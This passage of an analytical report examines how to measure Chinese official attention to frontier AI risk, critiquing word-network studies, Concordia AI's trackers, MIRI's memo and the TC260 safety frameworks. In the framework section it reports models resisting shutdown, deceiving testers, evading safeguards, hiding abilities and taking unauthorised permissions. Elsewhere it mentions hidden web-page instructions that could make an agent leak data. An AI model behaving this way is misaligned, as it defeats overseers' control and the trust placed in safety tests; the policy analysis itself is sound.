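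Judging by the window counts, most uses of "stability" were probably right next to *anquan* or in passages that use it often. A word directly beside *anquan* shares 14 of its 15 windows with it, so nine such pairs would share 126, close to the reported 128. In Article 4, about a dozen words separate the two, which would leave at least a dozen windows with "stability" but not *anquan*, and the whole corpus has only seven such windows. The nine uses may still be about social order, for example in a phrase that pairs national security with social stability. The score can't show whether they are, but someone could check by reading the nine sentences.

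"Society" is better evidence for their interpretation. It occurs 43 times, and 64 percent of its windows contain *anquan*, well above the 37 percent expected by chance.

The contrast with the US is much weaker. "Robustness", the word closest to "safety" in the US texts, appears in 15 windows, which amounts to about one use, and 14 of them also contain "safety". A single list with the two words side by side would produce that result. "Reliability" also has about one use. Only the EU finding is based on a lot of text, with 83 uses of "health", though the EU's AI Act repeats "health" and "safety" as a set phrase.

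The windows may not cover comparable stretches of text either, so words counted as near each other in one network may be farther apart in another. The same calculation gives about 7,400 windows for the EU and 2,000 for the US. The AI Act alone is many times longer than 7,400 words, so Guo and Zhang's program seems to have dropped most ordinary words from the English texts. The 49 words in their appendix make up about 80 percent of the EU tokens and 96 percent of the American ones, but only 35 percent of the Chinese. Fifteen tokens could therefore span several sentences in the American text but far less in the Chinese.

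These calculations mean that the differences between "health", "robustness" and "stability" shouldn't count as a measurement of differences in what the three governments regulate. The calculations don't refute the broader argument that the governments regulate different things, since their laws provide other evidence for it.

### International texts among domestic rules

Guo and Zhang name only one Chinese document as part of their corpus, the Global AI Governance Initiative. It can't be the source of the stability finding, because the Chinese text on the CAC's website doesn't contain 稳定 ("stability"). That text uses *anquan* six times, which is at most 3 percent of the 196 uses in the whole Chinese corpus.

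Much of the rest seems to come from domestic rules on online content. The five Chinese words with the highest eigenvector centrality are "generation and synthesis" (生成合成), "label" (标识), "content" (内容), "add" (添加) and "service provider" (服务提供者). All five are central to a March 2025 regulation that requires service providers to label AI-generated material with visible marks and hidden metadata, according to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Four of them appear in one phrase of the Chinese text, which requires providers to add visible labels to generated and synthetic content.

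Guo and Zhang infer from these words that China mainly governs the flow of information. That may be true of Chinese regulation as a whole. But one short regulation that repeats the same few words can produce a tight cluster, and eigenvector centrality gives high scores to words in tight clusters. Without that regulation, the centre of the network might look quite different.

The network is of little use for measuring attention to frontier risk. Neither *shikong* ("loss of control") nor *kekong* ("controllable") is among the 20 words closest to *anquan* or among the 49 Chinese words in the appendix. Domestic regulators wrote much of the corpus, and most of their rules are about other problems, so the absence of these two words from the lists doesn't mean that Chinese diplomats ignore loss of control.

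The network also cannot show change over time, because Guo and Zhang pooled the texts from all three years. They describe the result as a snapshot. A word that officials used only in 2023 counts the same as one they adopted in 2025.

### What a yearly network would need

A yearly network of China's international texts would need far more text than the four leading documents contain. Together they use *anquan* 45 times, less than a quarter of the count in Guo and Zhang's Chinese corpus, and they use *shikong* once. If Xi's 2026 speech is about 1,100 tokens long and the word beside *shikong* also occurs only once, a single clause would give the pair an NPMI of 0.97, almost the maximum.

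Recchia and Nulty (2017), in *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association*, studied this weakness using about a billion words of Wikipedia. They raised one word's frequency to the power of 0.75 in the formula, which lowers the scores of rare words. On seven of eight tests, this brought the results closer to people's judgements of which words are related. Results also improved when each co-occurrence of two words was counted once, rather than once for every window of text containing it. An analyst building a word network from policy texts could similarly count each use of *anquan* once, so that one pair of neighbouring words isn't counted 14 times because it falls in 14 windows.

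The analyst would also have to keep the type of text constant, for example by using only UN statements, and apply the same dictionary to every year. Protected words would be a bad idea, since the aim is to find which words are prominent. Recording how many documents contain each pair would help, because one long action plan can supply most of a year's links. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) presents a version of PMI that accounts for significance within documents as well as across the corpus.

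Finally, each change would need a margin of error. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) compares the company that two words keep and shows that the result is approximately an odds ratio, which has a simple confidence interval. An analyst can use the same calculation to compare one word in two texts. In the 2025 Action Plan, two of the 18 uses of *anquan* are in a phrase with *kekong*. In Xi's speech it is two of nine, so the share has doubled:

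> odds ratio = (2/7) / (2/16) = 2.3  
> standard error of its logarithm = √(1/2 + 1/7 + 1/2 + 1/16) = 1.1

The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 20, where 1 means no change, so the link between safety and controllability may have weakened or become much stronger. If the proportions stayed the same, each year would need about seven times as many uses of *anquan* for the interval to exclude 1.

Researchers increasingly combine automated analysis of AI policy with manual reading, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). With so few international texts, it makes sense to read them before automating the analysis. All 45 uses of *anquan* in the four documents, with their surrounding sentences, would fit on a few pages.

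## Concordia AI's reports and other trackers

Most foreigners who follow Chinese writing on AI risk rely on trackers rather than coding documents themselves. The trackers' staff regularly read the Chinese sources and pass on what seems important. The tracker most directly concerned with frontier risk is the "State of AI Safety in China" series by Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Concordia's staff have briefed organisations including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind on the findings.

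The first edition, published in October 2023, ran to about 160 pages, according to the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023). Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other guests at the British AI safety summit. The second edition, from May 2024, is a set of 107 slides. Further editions came out in 2025 and July 2026, the latter with an interactive companion website, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

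### What the series counts

Concordia AI mostly counts research. For the May 2024 edition of its report, it collected papers and preprints on frontier AI safety to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, starting from April 2023. It published the dataset with a guide to the method, so outsiders can check its work. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives figures from the July 2026 edition.

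| Period | Frontier safety papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | 13 |
| Following six months | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the first rise. The averages imply about 42 papers in the first seven months and 90 in the next six:

> rate ratio = (90/6) / (42/7) = 2.5  
> standard error of its logarithm = √(1/90 + 1/42) = 0.19

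The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.6, so this result is much firmer than anything a keyword search finds in four diplomatic texts. The rise from June 2025 to April 2026 is less certain, with an interval from just above 1 to 2.4. It compares two single months, and monthly numbers are uneven because researchers often post papers around conference deadlines.

What grew is less clear, because Concordia AI included only papers on frontier models, mainly large models and models for scientific research. It chose this rule to keep the dataset clearly defined, and acknowledged that the rule left out many safety papers on smaller models. A team that had always studied how to fool image classifiers would enter the count when it switched to large language models, even if it cared no more about safety than before. The count also isn't compared with the total amount of Chinese research on large models.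 If that total grew two and a half times over the same months, the share devoted to safety stayed flat.

The same rule affects the comparison between research topics. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, made up a very small share of the papers in the May 2024 edition. Concordia AI attributed this partly to the rule, since much Chinese work on interpretability uses smaller models.

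The series also counts unofficial dialogues between China and Western countries, both Track 2 (experts only) and Track 1.5 (experts and officials). Concordia AI found eight such dialogues devoted to AI since 2022, two of them focused on frontier safety. The total is so small that one more dialogue on frontier safety would raise the share from 25 to 33 percent.

One of the two was the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" for AI. Concordia AI cited its meetings again in the chapter on expert views, as evidence of a consensus on red lines and of support for a minimum share of research funding for safety. Concordia AI said that the group was small, but a reader who tallied the signs of concern in each chapter would count some of the same people three times.

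### How it treats official texts

Concordia AI's reports cover international governance by describing selected events and quotations. The May 2024 edition covers China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit, a UN resolution, joint statements with France and African countries, and remarks by Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Concordia AI didn't give a rule for choosing these items or say how many other texts it considered.

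The missing total number of texts matters for any claim about change in attention. Suppose China issues 10 international texts on AI in one half-year and 30 in the next, and three in each period discuss frontier risk. A tracker that covers only the relevant texts will describe three in each period, so attention will appear steady even though the share of texts that discuss frontier risk has fallen from 30 to 10 percent.

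Concordia AI uses adjectives to describe how much attention a text gives to safety. It found "only a brief reference" to safety topics in the statement with African countries, and a "brief mention" of frontier risks in a TC260 standard. These judgments are probably fair, but they follow no codebook, so "brief" could mean a clause in one text and a paragraph in another.

In its summary, Concordia AI infers a "growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers" from the Bletchley signature, the French statement and the planned dialogue with the United States. These events are not enough to support that conclusion, because all three are agreements. To show that views had converged, one would also need to examine disagreements, such as proposals China rejected or wording its diplomats had removed.

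The later evidence points to the same division between counting research and describing policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reviews the previous year, covering the same areas as the first two editions and highlighting key developments in each. It adds projections for the coming year. The 2026 figures that EconoTimes reports cover papers, research groups and one laboratory's share of the papers, but none is a count of official texts or of passages in them.

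Concordia AI has nevertheless done part of the work such a count would require. It sorts domestic policy into layers by authority. In a 2024 talk, Ng, who oversees its international work, described these layers as running from harder measures to softer ones. Binding regulations are at one end and voluntary standards are near the other. An analyst could use the same layers to avoid treating a local plan as equal to a national law. Concordia AI also keeps a running list of Chinese governance documents, both domestic and international. The analyst could code these documents by hand, but would first need to find out how they are chosen for the list.

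### Safety, security and the scope rules

In the May 2024 edition, Concordia AI distinguished two meanings of the Chinese word *anquan*. It defined AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of AI systems against attack. The series covers safety and excludes the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data security and the physical security of the buildings where developers work.

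Concordia AI kept subjects that belong to both categories, including the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and how well frontier models resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

These rules help with texts that are mostly about something else. In February 2024, for example, TC260 completed China's first national standard on generative AI security. Concordia AI reported that most of it dealt with content security, and that TC260 named deception, self-replication and weapons as long-term risks but included no concrete measures against them. TC260 did set concrete requirements for content, which is good evidence that it gave content priority over those risks. Developers had to test at least 4,000 samples of their training data and find 96 percent of them acceptable.

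The rules also have drawbacks. Concordia AI excluded autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks. By the same rule, the consensus between Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons would be outside its scope, although the MIRI memo includes it among China's promising signals. Two trackers could therefore differ on attention in 2024 because one excludes military subjects.

Concordia AI translates 人工智能安全 as "AI safety/security" when its meaning is unclear, which shows the ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere. Guo and Zhang drew a similar conclusion from their word networks. Each use of the term needs a note on what the writer wanted to protect, and from what.

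### How 13 groups became 11

Concordia AI listed 13 key research groups working on AI safety in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, a 15 percent decline in the number listed.

The rule had changed in between. For the May 2024 list, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors of each paper, who had probably guided the research. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers held such a position on three or more frontier safety papers. Concordia AI called this a much higher bar than before. It removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023, merged two groups at Tsinghua University because the same scientist led the relevant research in both, and added four new ones:

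> 13 − 5 − 1 + 4 = 11

If the five dropped groups had still met the old bar, and the Tsinghua groups had stayed separate, the list would have grown from 13 groups to 17. The choice of rule therefore turns a 31 percent rise into a 15 percent fall, from 13 to 11, while the monthly number of papers more than doubled. Concordia AI explained this beside the figure and said that interest among research groups was increasing. But people often cite figures without the explanation, and a chart showing only the drop from 13 to 11 would look like convincing evidence of declining interest.

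The July 2026 edition lists 28 key groups, up from 11, and 20 of them are at universities. The same caution applies to this increase, which measures growth only if the threshold for inclusion was the same in both years. Even a fixed threshold becomes easier to meet as researchers publish more. Monthly output in April 2026 was almost four times the average of early 2024, so a group that once produced one qualifying paper a year could now produce about four by keeping pace with the field. The number of groups and the number of papers therefore largely measure the same growth.

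The fix is to apply the new rule to the older material, as with a revised term list or codebook. Concordia AI has the dataset to do this for papers since April 2023.

### Events and their implications

Between editions, Concordia AI's newsletter reports on individual events. Many items give the facts under the heading "Background" and the staff's interpretation under "Implications", so someone coding the newsletter can use the facts without the interpretation.

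In issue 21, for example, Concordia AI covered the 2025 legislative plans of China's cabinet and parliament. The cabinet's plan refers to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", which a keyword search would record as a mention. In its heading, Concordia AI wrote that the plans did not prioritise an AI law but kept it on the agenda. That judgement requires knowledge of earlier plans, which a keyword search can't provide.

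Concordia AI sometimes combines fact and interpretation in one sentence. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, its staff wrote in AI Safety in China that a new clause signalled continued policy attention to AI development and safety, but introduced no new legal requirements. Anyone can check the law for new requirements, but the claim about policy attention is an inference about what lawmakers care about. They could equally have wanted to mention AI without changing the rules.

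The newsletter's irregular schedule also makes it a poor source of counts. Concordia AI launched it as a fortnightly, but *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers January to March 2025 in one long issue. It came out late because staff had been busy with the Paris AI summit and other projects, and the editors planned to publish monthly from then on. Issues 28 to 31 appeared within seven weeks in September and October 2026.

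Counting items per month would partly measure how busy the staff were. The share of issues that mention loss of control would also be skewed, because longer issues have more chances to mention it. An analyst who wants a time series should use the date of each event rather than the date of the issue.

The newsletter also covers more topics than the reports' scope rules would allow. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* covers official warnings about OpenClaw, an AI agent. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plugins, known software flaws and hidden instructions on web pages that could make the agent leak data. The state security ministry followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Much of this is AI security by the May 2024 report's definition. Later issues cover export controls and employment. A researcher who used the newsletter to extend the reports' findings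 beyond their publication dates could mistake its broader scope for an increase in concern.

### A platform that tests models

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates the safety of AI models. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it said that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold.

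The index measures models, so it can't show whether attention in official texts rose or fell. Diplomats could issue more warnings in a year when the tested models became safer. The index may still be useful alongside a text count, because an analyst could see when risk scores rose but the language of official texts stayed the same.

Comparisons within the platform also need care, because Concordia AI launched version 2.0 on 19 July 2026, less than a month before it reported the severalfold rise. Some or all of the increase may reflect more dangerous models, but measuring how much would require scoring the same models with both versions.

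### An observer that takes part

Concordia AI works in the field it describes, advising on policy and organising training for researchers. It has also received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, which it disclosed in the May 2024 edition as a possible conflict of interest. It added that no government or political group funded it and that its paid work was unconnected to the report.

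Concordia AI sometimes assesses its own partners, which is a more direct problem. In that edition it judged one committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed association, to be the alliance's most active on frontier safety. It mentioned 28 slides later that it served as the committee's deputy chief expert. The judgement may well be right, since the committee had published a safety benchmark, but readers who stopped at the slide containing it wouldn't know that Concordia AI had a stake in it.

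Shanghai AI Lab is a more important case. In 2025, the state-backed laboratory published a strategy with Concordia AI for reducing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. In the 2026 edition, Concordia AI found that the laboratory had co-authored about one in ten Chinese frontier safety papers.

The rise in the paper count doesn't depend on this relationship. If the partner laboratory accounted for a tenth of the 57 papers in April 2026, removing them would leave about 51, still well above the roughly 36 from all groups in June 2025.

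Expert opinion cannot be checked in this way. Concordia AI hosted its own safety forum at the World AI Conference in both 2025 and 2026, and its newsletter covered the conference each time. A forum on frontier safety gives Chinese scientists a reason to speak publicly about the subject. Their remarks are evidence of what they think, but there would be fewer to report without the event.

The group of experts involved is also small. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety research, lists Tse, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin on its steering committee. The May 2024 edition names Xue, Yao and Zhang as examples of Chinese experts who take frontier risks seriously. People who share a concern naturally end up on the same committees. A member who runs a tracker will know these experts' views very well and may know less about the views of scientists who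 never attend.

Concordia AI also takes a public position. Tse rejected the belief that China doesn't care about AI safety in an opinion piece for *Time*, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*. A Concordia AI delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Tse and Ng said one topic of their talks with American groups was possible international coordination to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and scientists took the risks.

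Judging by its publications, Concordia AI reports evidence of low Chinese concern about frontier AI risk, even though an organisation that hopes for such cooperation has a reason to find concern. In May 2024 it wrote that China's top leaders were promoting both development and safety "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". It noted that the government's annual work report did not mention large models. It also quoted the science minister's view that "development is the greatest security", and said it could not easily verify Ant Group's claim that a fifth of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics. In late 2025 the key takeaways in Concordia AI's newsletter included the low priority that CAICT gave to loss of control.

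Concordia AI was similarly careful with opinion polls. A March 2024 poll by the news outlet The Paper found that 63 percent of respondents thought AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. Concordia AI pointed out that more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35 and that it was unclear what they understood by "loss of control".

Concordia AI's main advantage is access. Staff who attend closed or unpublished sessions can report remarks that no corpus contains, such as Li Qiang's full speech in 2025. They also know which of the impressively named committees matter. But outsiders can't check these reports against a text. It seems reasonable to trust Concordia AI's factual accounts, treat its paper counts as data, and get a second opinion on its judgements about how much Chinese officials care about frontier AI risk.

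Concordia AI's expanding role in the field could distort comparisons between editions of its reports. It co-hosted a one-day forum on safety and alignment in Beijing in 2023, worked on a laboratory's risk strategy in 2025 and was running a model-testing platform by 2026. As it takes part in more of the field, more of the events it records will be partly its own work. A steady bias would do little harm to comparisons over time, because it would affect every edition equally.

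### MIRI's list of promising signals

In July 2026 MIRI published a three-page memo listing 12 items that show Chinese willingness to coordinate on AI. The memo includes only promising signals, as its title indicates. MIRI did not explain how it chose the items or say which statements it left out. A fuller list would likely include the science minister's remark about development.

The memo shows that at least one senior Chinese figure has raised these dangers, since that takes only one genuine quotation. But like Wasil and Durgin's compilation, it can't show how common such statements are.

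The memo also can't show a trend, because its yearly counts reflect which quotations were readily available and how MIRI grouped them. If each item is assigned to the year of its earliest statement, the memo has five items from 2023, one from 2024, four from 2025 and two from 2026. Treating these counts as a measurement would imply that Chinese concern was highest before most of the events MIRI considers encouraging.

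The 12 items are also different kinds of evidence. Six come from Chinese leaders, diplomats or the foreign ministry, one is the Bletchley Declaration, and the other five are about experts and the association some of them lead. Zeng Yi appears in four of the 12. The passage from Premier Li's 2025 speech calls for a global governance framework but doesn't name any danger. By the definitions used in this field, it is evidence of interest in cooperation but little evidence of attention to frontier risk.

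Small errors in such a list can make events look more connected than they were. MIRI dates the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025 and says that Andrew Yao, one of the association's leaders, warned "not long after" that AI would deceive people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the launch as February 2025, at least four months before the newspaper report that MIRI cites for the warning. Carnegie published its study of the association, which MIRI also cites, in June, so MIRI may have confused the two dates. The mistake doesn't affect Yao's words, but it would put the association's founding in the wrong place on a timeline.

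MIRI's and Concordia AI's collections are not independent of each other either. MIRI took one of Zeng's statements from a translation website that Concordia AI runs. Both also reported Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025, in which he warned against reckless competition over AI. Anyone merging the two collections would need to remove the duplicates first.

### Trackers with stated rules

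ChinAI chooses its material in an unusually open way. Jeffrey Ding lists several Chinese articles in one issue, and readers vote on which he should translate. ChinAI featured the announcement of CAICT's 2026 safety evaluations after such a vote. The rule is clear, but the selection reflects the interests of Ding's subscribers. If they grew more worried about AI safety, the number of translations on the subject would rise even if Chinese authors wrote no more about it.

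According to the China AI Bulletin, its editors monitor government filings, standards, laboratory releases and industry news, and cover five areas, including technical safety publications. The Bulletin does not explain how they decide what is important enough to include, so a missing item could mean that nothing happened or that the editors had better material that week.

Concordia AI's database of research papers comes closest of these collections to a sample with a stated selection rule. None of the trackers has a comparable rule for China's international texts, though adding one would take little work. A tracker's staff could record every Chinese statement on AI at the UN and every opening speech at the World AI Conference, whether or not it mentioned a frontier risk. Including the texts that don't mention one would provide the denominator, missing from the present trackers, needed to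 calculate how often frontier risks come up.

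## What changed between 2023 and 2026

Chinese authorities now describe loss of control of AI in more detail than in 2023, propose more measures against it and let more senior people speak about it. These changes came at different times. TC260 had described a runaway AI by September 2024. As far as outsiders know, Xi did not name loss of control in a published speech until July 2026, and he did not describe how it might happen.

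Three separate scales show the difference. They apply here to loss of control only:

- **Explicitness:** 1 for a general call to keep AI under control, 2 for naming the danger, 3 for describing how it might happen.
- **Countermeasure:** 0 for none aimed at the danger, 1 for a general call to act, 2 for a type of measure such as monitoring, 3 for a mechanism that engineers could build.
- **Seniority:** 1 for an expert, 2 for a standards committee, 3 for a regulator, ambassador or vice-minister, 4 for a minister, vice-premier or premier, 5 for the president.

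| Date | Text or speaker | Explicitness | Countermeasure | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun at the UN | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, announced by Xi | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| September 2024 | TC260's framework 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang at the World AI Conference | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| September 2025 | TC260's framework 2.0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | 2 | 2 | 3 |
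| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| September 2026 | TC260's framework 3.0 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 |

The May 2026 guidelines, which the CAC issued jointly with other bodies, list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and let users keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Framework 3.0 scores 2 because it calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A coder might raise that to 3 because of its appendix on managing agents' risks.

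Adding the scales together would be a mistake because very different texts can get the same total. Framework 2.0, a technical document that proposes an off switch, scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Xi's 2026 speech, in which the relevant passage is a single clause, scores 2 + 1 + 5 = 8. The president and the premier never score above 1 for countermeasures in this table. Leaders' speeches rarely contain engineering detail, so a fair test of change needs to compare the same kind of text from each year.

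### One framework in three editions

TC260's framework comes closest to such a series. TC260 released the three editions on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, always during the annual cybersecurity week, so diplomatic events didn't set the dates. The second edition kept the first's overall structure and added detail, according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. The third still classifies risks, then sets out technical responses and then broader governance, Xinhua reported.

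The drafting team has been less stable. The national computer emergency response centre organised the work on 2.0, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the official announcement. For 3.0, Xinhua lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the drafters. Some differences between the editions may therefore reflect new drafters.

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
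|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might copy itself and compete with people for control | Adds a principle on preventing loss of control, and emergency stops | Reports models that resisted shutdown or deceived testers |
| Self-accelerating AI | No sudden jump in the scenario | Intelligence might make a sudden, unexpected leap | AI already shows signs of improving itself |
| Open-source models | Little or nothing | Defects spread to later models, and criminals can train malicious ones | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |

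The largest addition of countermeasures against loss of control came in 2025. In 2024, TC260 had described an AI seizing control but proposed nothing aimed at that danger. In 2025 it added an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control, where it called for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

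TC260's 2024 edition classed AI that seizes control as an ethics problem. The most noticeable change in the 2026 edition is that it lists misbehaviour among the flaws of current models, alongside hallucination and hacking through malicious prompts. A model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control and interrupt AI systems, and to trust the results of safety tests.

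TC260 also kept the 2025 principle on preventing loss of control, but its main example is now the behaviour of AI agents. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website had explained the 2025 principle as a guard against threats to human survival and described a scenario of AI "breaking loose". *Shikong* ("loss of control") now covers milder and more immediate failures than before. Under Apollo Research's grading, many of the agent failures would count as deviation or bounded loss of control, not strict loss of control. A count of *shikong* in official texts could rise simply because companies have deployed more agents.

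Page counts support the same conclusion. The appendix on agent risks takes up nine of the 47 pages of Chinese text before the acknowledgements (19 percent), while the appendix on trustworthy AI takes up two.

TC260 went further on AI that speeds up its own development. In 2025 it treated a leap in intelligence as a possibility. Its 2026 preface describes a trend already under way, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. TC260 asks whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it, but its only response in the preface is to call for attention and vigilance. The passage therefore scores high for explicitness and low for countermeasures.

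The coverage of weapons knowledge has the opposite imbalance between the first two editions. TC260 explained the danger better but changed the countermeasure little. In 2025 it named retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers, as a way for extremists to reach such knowledge. Sheehan and Singer say the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in dual-use knowledge. But the countermeasure they quote, keeping sensitive material out of training data, was already in the 2024 edition and wouldn't stop a model from looking the material up.

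According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 text was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-source models with open weights (published parameters that anyone can download and alter). They were unsatisfied with its remedy, which was to strengthen assessment of how defects spread. In 2026 TC260 named a more basic problem, that users can weaken or remove a model's safeguards. In a state television programme reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said the new edition drew red lines for downloading and using such models.

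TC260 begins the same paragraph by criticising closed models. It says their makers design the safeguards alone, the rules are opaque and outsiders can hardly audit them. These are real weaknesses, but the comparison also suits China, whose developers promote open models. A coder should record both halves of the paragraph, because quoting only one would misrepresent TC260's position.

Changes to headings can also look like changes in attention. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the second edition added "derivative" risks, meaning wider effects on society such as lost jobs. But Geopolitechs lists derivative risks for the first edition too, and includes self-aware AI among them. Whatever the category was called, the 2024 text already contained the scenario of AI competing for control, so an analyst who tracked only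 category names might date that concern a year too late.

News coverage gives a rough idea of what officials wanted the Chinese public to notice. In its report on the 2026 edition, the state broadcaster CCTV stressed the grading of risks and the practicality of the measures. An official from the CAC's support centre spoke about contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the need to test guardrails regularly. The report didn't mention loss of control. This is only one report, but it suggests that state television didn't consider the passages foreign readers find most striking to be newsworthy.

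### Who speaks about the danger

The speakers who used the explicit phrase became steadily more senior, from experts, an ambassador and a vice-minister in 2023 to the president in 2026. But Xi had already backed the idea of human control in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes a clause on keeping AI under human control. Vice Minister Wu repeated that clause at the British summit a few weeks later.

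Zhang Jun used the explicit language at the UN in July 2023, TC260 included it in a technical scenario in 2024 and a principle in 2025, and Xi used it in 2026. Between Zhang's and Xi's statements, leaders kept to broader wording. Premier Li spoke of red lines in January 2024 and of human control in July 2025, and Vice Premier Ding warned against reckless competition in January 2025.

The choice of speaker also depends on the event. Concordia AI reported that Li opened the World AI Conference in 2025 and took this as a sign of continued high-level support for the conference. Xi opened it a year later. He may have done so because AI had become more important to the economy and to diplomacy, and any presidential speech on AI governance would probably mention risk. The change of speaker is therefore better evidence that AI as a whole had moved up the agenda than that frontier risk had.

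The usual way of presenting such a record also builds in a rise. "The most senior person to mention the risk so far" can go up but never down. It also tends to go up as leaders give more speeches. Suppose the president has a 10 percent chance of naming loss of control in any speech on AI, and that chance never changes:

> one speech: 10 percent  
> five speeches: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

A fairer record would list the highest-ranking speaker for each year and the number of speeches on AI by people of that rank, including speeches that did not mention the danger. Most of Xi's earlier speeches on AI are public only in summary, so that number is uncertain for the years before 2026.

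Officials have only partly taken up Xi's clause, which suggests that it has not become the new standard. Xi and Trump held a summit in September 2026 and met again in Shenzhen in November. The Chinese account of the second meeting returned to "human control", the 2023 wording. TC260 used *shikong* in the heading of a principle in framework 3.0, but it had used the same heading before Xi spoke.

### Warnings and dismissals in late 2026

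In September 2026, several Chinese authorities warned about AI within a few days of each other. Concordia AI headlined its 10 September newsletter "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". "AIxBio" refers to the dangers of AI in biology, including help with making biological weapons.

The warning matters because it came from a regulator, which, unlike TC260, can impose duties on developers. It also puts two severe risks together, whereas the arms control white paper of November 2025 linked AI only to chemicals. On the scales above, the headline supports a 2 for explicitness and a 3 for seniority, but a countermeasure score would require the regulator's own wording, including any task it assigned. Until an analyst has that wording, the warning belongs in a timeline, with the headline recorded as Concordia AI's summary.

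Three days later the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, published an article that only partly fits the pattern. Chen warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But he also wrote that hostile use of AI could threaten political, institutional and ideological security, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be created swiftly.

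Chen outranks the regulator and was specific about the source of the danger, which was hostile people using AI to carry out an attack. Anyone who recorded the article only as "a minister warns of AI risk" would mistakenly count it as a warning about loss of control, in which an AI escapes its makers.

Statements to foreign audiences were more varied:

- In September 2024, the month of the first framework, China used a UN summit to announce help for developing countries to build AI capacity, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.
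- In autumn 2025, Xi told Trump that the two countries had good prospects for cooperation in AI, as AI Safety in China reported.
- In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.
- In September 2026, China's deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, urged governments to be careful with military AI, to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race.

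None of these remarks, as reported, mentioned loss of control. Sun Lei warned of a possible catastrophe, but one caused by governments misjudging each other. The two UN statements of 2026 came within weeks of Xi's speech, so Chinese diplomats were not routinely repeating its explicit wording when they spoke about AI.

Others in China rejected foreign warnings. After Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state-run newspaper Global Times attacked this as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. On state television, Wen Yuheng said it was one-sided to treat China's progress in AI as a threat to American security. Neither response is evidence that its author thinks advanced AI is safe. Wen was answering a claim about national security, and a writer who believes AI might escape control can still suspect that a rival wants to slow China down.

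Codebooks should therefore separate rejecting a danger from rejecting the person who warns of it. They should also specify which part of a page to code. The China Daily page with Wen's interview contains the word "fearmongering" in a link to another article, about Western politicians and Chinese goods. A program that collected the whole page would count the word as a dismissal of AI risk.

### What the rival interpretations weigh

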